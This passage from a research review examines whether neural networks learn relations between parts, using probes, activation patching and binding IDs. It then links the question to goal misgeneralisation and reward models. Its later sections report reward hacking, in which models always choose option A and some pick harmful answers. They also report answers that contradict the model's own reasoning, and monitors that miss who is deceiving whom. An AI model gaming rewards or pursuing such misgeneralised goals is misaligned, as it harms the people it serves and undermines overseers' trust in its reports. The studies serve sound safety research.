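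In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) ran a similar test on small language models. Each problem gave an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two symbols to complete in the same way. For instance, after "ga ti ti", the correct completion of "bo du" is "du". In some training sets, any symbol could appear as A or B. In others, half the symbols appeared only as A and half only as B, so a model could identify the pattern from the third symbol without comparing it with the others.

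All the models did almost perfectly on new problems like those in their training, so this test did not distinguish them. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the symbols, models that had learned fixed roles with only 100 symbols failed, while those with much larger vocabularies still succeeded.

### What the human tests could establish

The experiments on people can also serve as tests of a learned concept, but each excludes different explanations.

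| Result | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram: the system recognises both objects made from the same pieces | A concept that depends only on pieces of that size | Larger parts, such as a whole head; a template for each object |
| Composite: an irrelevant half interferes more when the halves are aligned | Judging each half without regard to where the other is | A template; interference in the decision; new shapes where the halves meet |
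| Part-whole: the system identifies a part better in its original whole than alone | Judging each part separately | Parts that interact wherever they are; a whole that resembles the training examples |
| Part-whole, with other parts moved: the advantage shrinks | A concept that depends only on which parts are present | A template |
| Transfer: the system recognises a relation between new parts | Stored templates of the training examples | Loose part detectors; a simpler rule that happens to work for the new parts |

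A system could have a relational concept and still fail the composite and part-whole tests. These tests measure whether parts influence one another, which Biederman's structural descriptions do not require. In some systems such influence would be a fault. For example, if a language model has to grade only the first paragraph of an answer, the second shouldn't affect the grade.

Transfer to new parts comes closest to testing whether a learned concept includes a relation. The test is more convincing when, as in the anagram control, the experimenter arranges the same new parts in two ways and requires the right answer to both. The experiment with layouts of unfamiliar letters, described earlier, did essentially this.

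### Why probes need controls

Behaviour alone often can't show how a network reaches its answer, so researchers also examine its internal activity. But a probe trained on that activity can detect information that the network doesn't use, and it can also succeed because of what the probe itself has learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this second problem. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activity of an early language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so the probes had to memorise which label went with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined

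selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise so much that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of probe can therefore matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

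Besides using random labels as a control, researchers need to compare a probe's accuracy with the score from always giving the most common answer. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. A network needs this information to match each deer with its own legs, for instance. Their best probe was right 90.2% of the time on a large DINOv2 model, but always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches come from different objects.

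*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) points out that object size, object class and the distance between patches are correlated in natural images. A probe might therefore do well partly by using distance, since nearby patches are more likely to belong to the same object. Class is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' probe could distinguish two identical red cars in a test picture in DINOv2's middle layers.

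### From probes to interventions

A causal intervention tests whether a network uses information about how parts are arranged. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probes in a vision transformer that counted black shapes with perfect accuracy. They copied the activity at one shape in a picture of two shapes to the same shape in a picture where it was alone. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although probes could not accurately read the count from the activity at a shape. In the last layers, probes could read the count from that activity with over 90% accuracy, but copying it did not change the answer.

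### How vision transformers compare objects

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, used both methods to study how transformers classify two objects as the same or different. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. A harder task was to determine whether the relation within one pair of objects ("same" or "different") matched the relation within another. Children under six find this kind of task difficult. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP and DINOv2 were at least 97% accurate on both tasks.

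In CLIP's early layers, patches mostly attended to other patches of the same object. Around the middle of the network, attention shifted to the other object in the pair and then, in the harder task, to the other pair. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages. A transformer trained from scratch on the simpler task had no clear stages, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee them.

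Interventions supported this account. Lepori and colleagues could replace an object's colour in the early layers without disturbing its shape, or the reverse, and the network's answer changed accordingly. They also gave both objects the same artificial colour, one that matched none in the pictures. A network that only recognised familiar pairs should not then have answered "same". This one often did when the artificial colour was the sum of two real ones, less often when it was a blend, and never when it was a random vector. The comparison is therefore not limited to memorised pairs, but it does not work on arbitrary contents.

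For the harder task, they trained a probe to classify each pair as "same" or "different" from the network's activity. It was almost perfect from layer 5 onward. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the activity of a "same" pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the network treat the pair as different. It did not do so reliably in later layers, although the probe remained accurate there. As a control, they added the direction that a pair already had. This had little effect, so the change in the answer came from the content of the added vector, not just from disturbing the network.

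Lepori and colleagues also encouraged the stages by adding penalties to the training of new transformers. On the simpler task, encouraging the attention pattern raised accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and colour from 76.0% to 92.3%. On the harder task, the transformers did no better than guessing until the researchers combined two penalties, one to encourage the attention pattern and one to keep shape and colour separate. Accuracy on unseen combinations then reached 77.4%. This is good evidence that the stages help, at least with simple objects placed neatly within the patches. But sameness is not an arrangement, so we can't tell from this study whether networks represent "above" in a similar way.

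### How language models keep facts apart

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how language models remember which attribute belongs to which person. A model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives the members of each pair a matching label, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the activity for each word:

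activity at a name = vector for the name + vector for its ID

activity at a country = vector for the country + vector for its ID

If the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose ID matches his, swapping the two countries' IDs should make it place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's IDs as well should restore the original answers, because each person would again match the right country.

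Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 examples, then used it to make these swaps in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the original text.

| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
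| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The IDs also worked with new contents. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from a version of the task with three people and countries, which reduced the model to guessing. They then inserted IDs estimated from other tasks. IDs from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's own IDs and 33% for guessing. This experiment is the test with new parts, carried out inside the network, and a template for particular names and countries could not pass it.

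The IDs record which things go together, but not how they are related. The same ID could link Alice to France whether she lives there or has just left. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

Li and Webb found similar IDs in small models trained from scratch, including a simple network without attention. Swapping the IDs always changed the answer if any symbol could be either a name or an attribute, but did so only 44% of the time if each symbol had a fixed role. These results count against the suggestion that networks need dedicated mechanisms to learn relations, and again suggest that the variety of the training examples matters.

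### Longer lists and pictures

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that position in a list is only part of the explanation. The researchers designed pairs of texts so that different mechanisms would give different answers after patching, which copies the model's activity from one run into another. The original text might say that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the other text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what she loves. When the activity from that question is patched into the original run, a model that looks up the second fact will answer "jam". One that looks up Ann will answer "ale", and one that has already found the answer "pie" will look for that word in the original text.

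With 20 facts, models relied mainly on position for the first and last facts. For facts in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and they relied more on the other two mechanisms. The pattern appeared in nine models, and a combination of all three mechanisms predicted the probabilities of their answers with 95% agreement. A test with only two facts may therefore show only part of how a model handles relations.

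Models that answer questions about pictures seem to use similar labels. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found labels based on an object's position, regardless of what the object was. When models matched features to the wrong objects, the paper traced the errors to failures of these labels. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* found that much of the information about position lies outside the objects. Probes could read the order of three objects from the background above and below them. Swapping the activity of the objects alone did not reliably change a model's answer, but swapping it along with the activity of the surrounding strips of background did.

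In the same paper, the researchers then strengthened the probes' directions while the models processed ordinary photographs. This corrected 40% of one model's errors about left, right, above and below, and 54% of another's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. The researchers chose the strength separately for each picture, which may have inflated these figures somewhat, but the improvement remained when they chose it on other examples. A probe for horizontal order corrected errors about vertical order almost as often as a vertical probe did (33% and 35%). The researchers take this as evidence of a shared code for order, though the intervention might also improve the use of spatial information in general.

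### How the tests can mislead

A wide range of intervention methods can create activity that the network would never produce by itself (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). The network's answer may then change through a pathway that it doesn't normally use, although *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes a dispute over how common this is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, flags altered activity that is too far from the normal range.

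A method that is too flexible can also find a relation that the network doesn't represent. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), complex enough mappings matched a network's activity to a proposed algorithm almost perfectly, even when the network couldn't do the task. Simple mappings, random-direction controls and tests on new examples reduce this risk.

Behavioural tests have their own problems, partly because rearranged pictures look strange and have seams between their pieces. Cutting up and reassembling every picture, including those with the right arrangement, makes the comparison fairer. The parts that meet at each seam will still differ between arrangements, so it is useful to also test a network with small receptive fields, such as BagNet. If that network can distinguish the arrangements, local cues are enough to tell them apart.

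Very high or low scores can hide the effect of rearranging parts. Suppose a network answers "bucket" whenever its internal score is above 5, and moving the handle lowers the score from 12 to 7. The answer stays the same despite the large drop. If the experiment uses new parts that the network can't recognise, the score will be near zero in every arrangement, even if the network's concept is relational. Experimenters should therefore record the scores as well as the answers, and check that the network can recognise the new parts.

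People need to take the same test as the network, with the same pictures and choices. Otherwise, a drop in performance that people share, like CLIP's on finely shuffled photographs, might be mistaken for a difference between networks and people.

The competing cues must also be equally easy to detect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. In the original version of this experiment, shrinking the image made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time, which could make an agent seem to prefer gems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek corrected this and trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, which set their initial weights and training mazes. Most strongly preferred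 the yellow gem, but several had no preference. When the line was green, some agents preferred the line and others the gem. A result from one trained network may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

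## Why would it matter for the goals that a trained system pursues?

A system that has learned only the parts of what its designers want might competently pursue those parts in the wrong relation. This is plausible, but the closest experiments don't test it, and mostly compare colour with shape. There is better evidence about reward models. Several reward models for images can barely distinguish a correct description from one with the same words in a different order.

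### From concepts to goals

Suppose Ben takes Amy's bicycle and leaves £100 in its place while Carl looks on. This is a sale if Amy agreed to it, but a theft if only Carl did. Both cases include the same people, the bicycle, the money and an agreement, and they differ in who agreed.

Now suppose a company trains a system to buy bicycles and rewards it for each sale. The argument has five steps:

1. The system's goal depends on the concepts it has learned. It can't aim for sales in particular if nothing inside it distinguishes a sale from a theft.
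2. Many intended goals are relational. The owner has to be the one who agrees, just as a nurse has to give each drug to the patient it was prescribed for.
3. In training, the right parts usually come in the right relation. If every agreement in the examples comes from the owner, the presence of an agreement predicts the reward as well as the owner's consent does.
4. A parts-only concept therefore earns full reward in training, which gives the system no reason to replace it.
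5. In new situations the parts can come in a different relation, and the system may pursue them anyway.

Searching for high-scoring outcomes can make the last step much worse. Suppose the system compares 1,000 plans, ten of which are thefts. If it picked at random, it would pick a theft 1% of the time. But Carl might agree to a price of £1, since the bicycle isn't his. A system that prefers low prices and can't distinguish thefts from sales would then score the thefts highest and choose one every time. Search has this effect only when the wrong relation offers some advantage, but theft and deception often do.

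*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the fourth and fifth steps more generally. If the training environment does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the other goal. Whether this happens depends on which goal the system learns more readily, as with the shortcuts described earlier.

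A parts-only concept could arise in the reward model or in the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers give a model is an imperfect proxy for what they want. A reward model that scores agreement without regard to who agreed would misspecify the goal. If the reward was correct throughout training but the agent learned to look for any agreement, that would be goal misgeneralisation.

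A system that fails to register a relation between parts can also be dangerous even if its goal is unaffected. In the York University article, Elder warns about systems that monitor traffic. Vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians partly hide one another, so the eye receives a jumble of fragments and the brain has to group them correctly. A system that perceives the fragments only individually could misjudge the risk to a cyclist. It might have the right goal and still fail because it does not know where the cyclist is.

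### Yellow lines and yellow gems

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation use agents that move through simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the original version of the maze experiment described earlier. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It still navigated well, so if its designers wanted it to reach lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

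Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out why, using 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. Trained agents took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

An agent sometimes touches the other object by accident. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in the maze, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time. They therefore counted an agent as fully preferring one object if it reached that object first in 80% of mazes.

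Much of the agents' behaviour has been traced to the way computers store colour. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones. On a black background, an agent that uses only green can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it may choose the gem without a general preference for colour over shape.

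Agents trained on black backgrounds split about evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The agents differed only in their random seed, so chance largely determined which colour values they used. Other results remain unexplained, such as why agents trained to reach a red line split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

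These experiments test colour against shape, not parts against arrangement. The line and the gem are single objects, and neither study rearranges the parts of a rewarded arrangement. But they do show that a correct reward can leave a goal undetermined, and that a random seed can then determine it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, and another 96 to reach one object and then a second. They tested the 108 agents on every pair of 24 objects, which makes 276 pairs. To summarise an agent's preferences, they gave each object a score and assumed that

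probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never seen in training.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents learned to value the second goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have. If the same is true of relations, an agent that has already learned to seek certain parts might be slow to learn the relation between them, though Brown and Young did not test this.

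### Coins, keys and chests

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent made roughly the opposite mistake to the one the argument predicts. It was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, having learned to head right rather than to seek the coin. Training therefore does not always favour parts over position, and the fourth step of the argument should be read as the claim that a parts-only concept is one of several that could earn full reward.

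Their experiment with keys and chests comes closer to the argument. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key, so a key was worth collecting only if there was a chest left for it to open. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It treated a key as valuable regardless of how many chests remained. This experiment varied the relative number of keys and chests rather than their arrangement, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys partly because it encountered them more often than it opened chests.

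### Reward models for images

Su, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, 2026) tested reward models that score how good an image is for a given prompt. They showed each model an image with a correct and an incorrect description, and checked which description scored higher. The table compares the results with how often each model agreed with people about which of two images was better. Guessing would score 50% throughout.

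| Model | Agreement with people's preferences | Same words in a different order (Winoground) | Positions, such as "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% |
| HPSv3, made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% |

ImageReward chose the correct description 96.1% of the time when the incorrect one added an object or attribute that was not in the image. It evidently detected parts much better than their positions. But it scored 83.9% on SugarCrepe's swapped descriptions, so its choices depend at least partly on relations.

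The last two rows are more worrying, because they show a model losing an ability it already had. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on people's preferences made it better at predicting those preferences and much worse at judging relations. Su and colleagues blame the training pairs. The two images in a pair share a prompt but often differ in style and quality as well as accuracy, so a model can learn to choose the more attractive one. HPSv3 was trained on over a million such pairs, and the loss still occurred.

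Their remedy is to add pairs with one image and two descriptions. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a(x), which depends only on image x, and m(x, c), which depends on how well description c matches it. The difference between the two scores is then

[a(x) + m(x, correct)] − [a(x) + m(x, incorrect)] = m(x, correct) − m(x, incorrect)

The attractiveness of the image cancels out, so the model can reduce its loss only by judging the match. Su and colleagues made about 24% of the training pairs this way. The resulting model agreed with people 66.3% of the time, almost as often as HPSv3. It also judged relations, positions and numbers much better overall than the other preference-trained models.

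To test search, they generated 50 images per prompt and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. For one image generator, the chosen image had the right objects, attributes, positions and numbers 78.1% of the time with their reward model and 75.7% with the next best. The improvement is small, so the other reward models' weakness at scoring relations may do only modest harm in this kind of search.

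A weak reward model can even improve the abilities it lacks. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) trained an image generator with CLIP as the reward, and the generator became better at counting and at giving objects the right attributes, although CLIP is poor at both. The training method compares images with others made for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

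If two images score 0.31 and 0.30, their advantages are +1 and −1. Even a tiny preference for the correct image is therefore enough to push training in the right direction, if it is consistent. A reward model that completely ignored arrangement would not provide this push.

Designers can also directly reward a system for getting spatial relations right. Tang, Feng and colleagues trained a reward model on over 80,000 pairs of images that tested spatial relations (*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, 2026). Using that model as the reward consistently improved how accurately an image generator placed objects.

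### Reward models and moral judgements in text

The evidence from text is less direct. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Whether a solution is correct depends on its relation to the question, but deleting the question had little effect on the scores. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it.

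The reward models may still have used the relation between question and solution, since pairing a solution with the wrong question changed the scores more than deleting the question did. Changing the numbers in the question often changed the scores even more. A worked solution usually reveals most of its question, so the question itself may have added little information.

Reward models can also respond to details that should not matter. In one set of mathematics problems, every correct answer was in a box and every incorrect one was under a heading. When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences on its questions persisted when the answers were paraphrased. Neither test rearranges the words to change the meaning, so neither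 shows whether reward models detect such a change.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) come closer to the bicycle example in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 descriptions of good or bad behaviour and changed a few words to alter the meaning. People and language models rated how ethical each act was, from −4 to 4.

| Description | People | GPT-4o-mini |
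|---|---|---|
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its key | −0.47 | 3.74 |
| Rescued an injured kitten from a tree | 3.05 | 3.78 |
| Rescued a tree from an injured kitten | 0.80 | 3.61 |

Across all 30 descriptions, changing the wording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Most of the changes replaced a word, as with the briefcase, so they test sensitivity to a new part. Only the kitten example keeps the same parts and reverses the relation between them, and one absurd sentence is weak evidence. GPT-4o-mini is also much less capable than current models.

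*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' moral judgements were fairly stable under superficial changes, but often changed when the same conflict was told from another person's point of view. They changed most often when the question was put differently. A model with a stable concept of theft should give the same verdict whoever tells the story.

### Would a capable model avoid the problem?

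Capable models may represent the relevant relations well, and they could surely explain why Carl's agreement doesn't make a sale. They also learned about sales and theft from a lot of text before they were trained with rewards. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a parts-only concept would shape a current language model's goals.

A model can represent something without its goal depending on it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained small language models on multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the right answer was always option A. The reward was correct on every question, but always choosing A earned as much as solving the problem. They tested the trained models on questions where the right answer was in a random position.

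After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and was right on only 26% of questions, compared with about 67% after training with shuffled answers. Some models worked out the right number and still chose A. In Qwen2.5-3B, a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer found such a mismatch on 19% of questions, while a language model acting as a judge found one on 66%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after ordinary training (0% and 6%).

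The habit sometimes spread to questions outside mathematics. When one option was harmful and the other was honest work, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful one 84% of the time if it was option A, and never if it was option B. The test repeated a single question, so it shows only that the habit could override the content of an answer. Larger Qwen models mostly did not show this habit, but Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time, so size alone does not prevent it.

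The same gap between what a model represents and what it reveals could make the wrong goal harder to notice. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) examined a small part of three language models' internal activity that researchers can translate into words, and that monitors might use to find out what a model is planning. Probes on the full activity could identify almost perfectly who was doing what to whom, but probes on the translatable part did worse than probes on a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads only the translatable part might therefore detect "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing who is deceiving whom.

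### Would varied training be enough?

Varied training helps a great deal when designers know what to vary. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. Variation was less effective in a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner. The agent still used the corner as a guide when the cheese was placed at random within a small region around it, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

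Rare examples may have little influence on ordinary training, which maximises average reward. If thefts make up one in 10,000 training examples, a system that mishandles all of them loses almost nothing on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that instead aims to minimise an agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward, which is still severe for a system that mishandles thefts.

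Correcting a goal after training is less reliable. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 200 more training steps with the answers shuffled. Some recovered on mathematics but kept choosing A in other subjects, where two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose it on about 84% of questions.

Varied training also depends on designers anticipating the relation that matters. They could include examples in which someone other than the owner agrees, and the system might learn that the owner has to agree. This relational concept would apply to owners and goods that were not in the training data. But it would be the wrong concept, because the system would still count a transaction as a sale if Ben had threatened Amy or lied to her about the price. A system that searches for cheap bicycles would then have a reason to use threats or lies to get them.

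### A direct test

None of these studies rewards an agent for reaching an arrangement and then changes how the parts are arranged. An experimenter could do this with the maze task. Suppose that in training the agent earns a reward for reaching any of 20 pairs of shapes, each with one shape inside the other, such as a dot inside a ring. The mazes also contain unrewarded pairs, made of other shapes that are always side by side. The agent can then identify the goal from either the shapes or their arrangement.

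After training, the agent chooses between two pairs in each maze. The table shows what agents with different concepts should prefer.

| Choice | Parts-only | Fixed-arrangement | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded shapes: inside or side by side | no preference | inside | inside |
| New shapes: inside or side by side | no preference | no preference | inside |
| Rewarded shapes side by side, or new shapes inside | rewarded shapes | unclear | new shapes |

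The crossed design described earlier can also test what an agent seeks, instead of how a network labels a picture. The maze experiments suggest several precautions. The shapes have to remain visible at the agent's resolution, because otherwise the test would measure accidental contact. The experimenter should also train at least 100 agents with different seeds and check that they still navigate well, so that poor navigation isn't mistaken for a different goal.

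If many agents chose the rewarded shapes even when they were side by side, a probe could test whether the agents represented "inside" without using it. Adding unrewarded side-by-side pairs of the same shapes to 2% or 10% of the training mazes would show how much variation is enough to correct the goal.

A similar test for language models could reward an assistant for releasing parcels with their owner's approval. In training, only owners would give approval. The test would use the same people and parcels, but sometimes a neighbour would approve the release. The experimenter would then ask the assistant who owned each parcel and who had approved its release. An assistant that answered both questions correctly but still released a parcel on a neighbour's approval would understand the relation but not act on it. If nearly all assistants refused to release these parcels, even when releasing more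 parcels earned more reward, that would be good evidence that the argument does not apply to models that already understand ownership.
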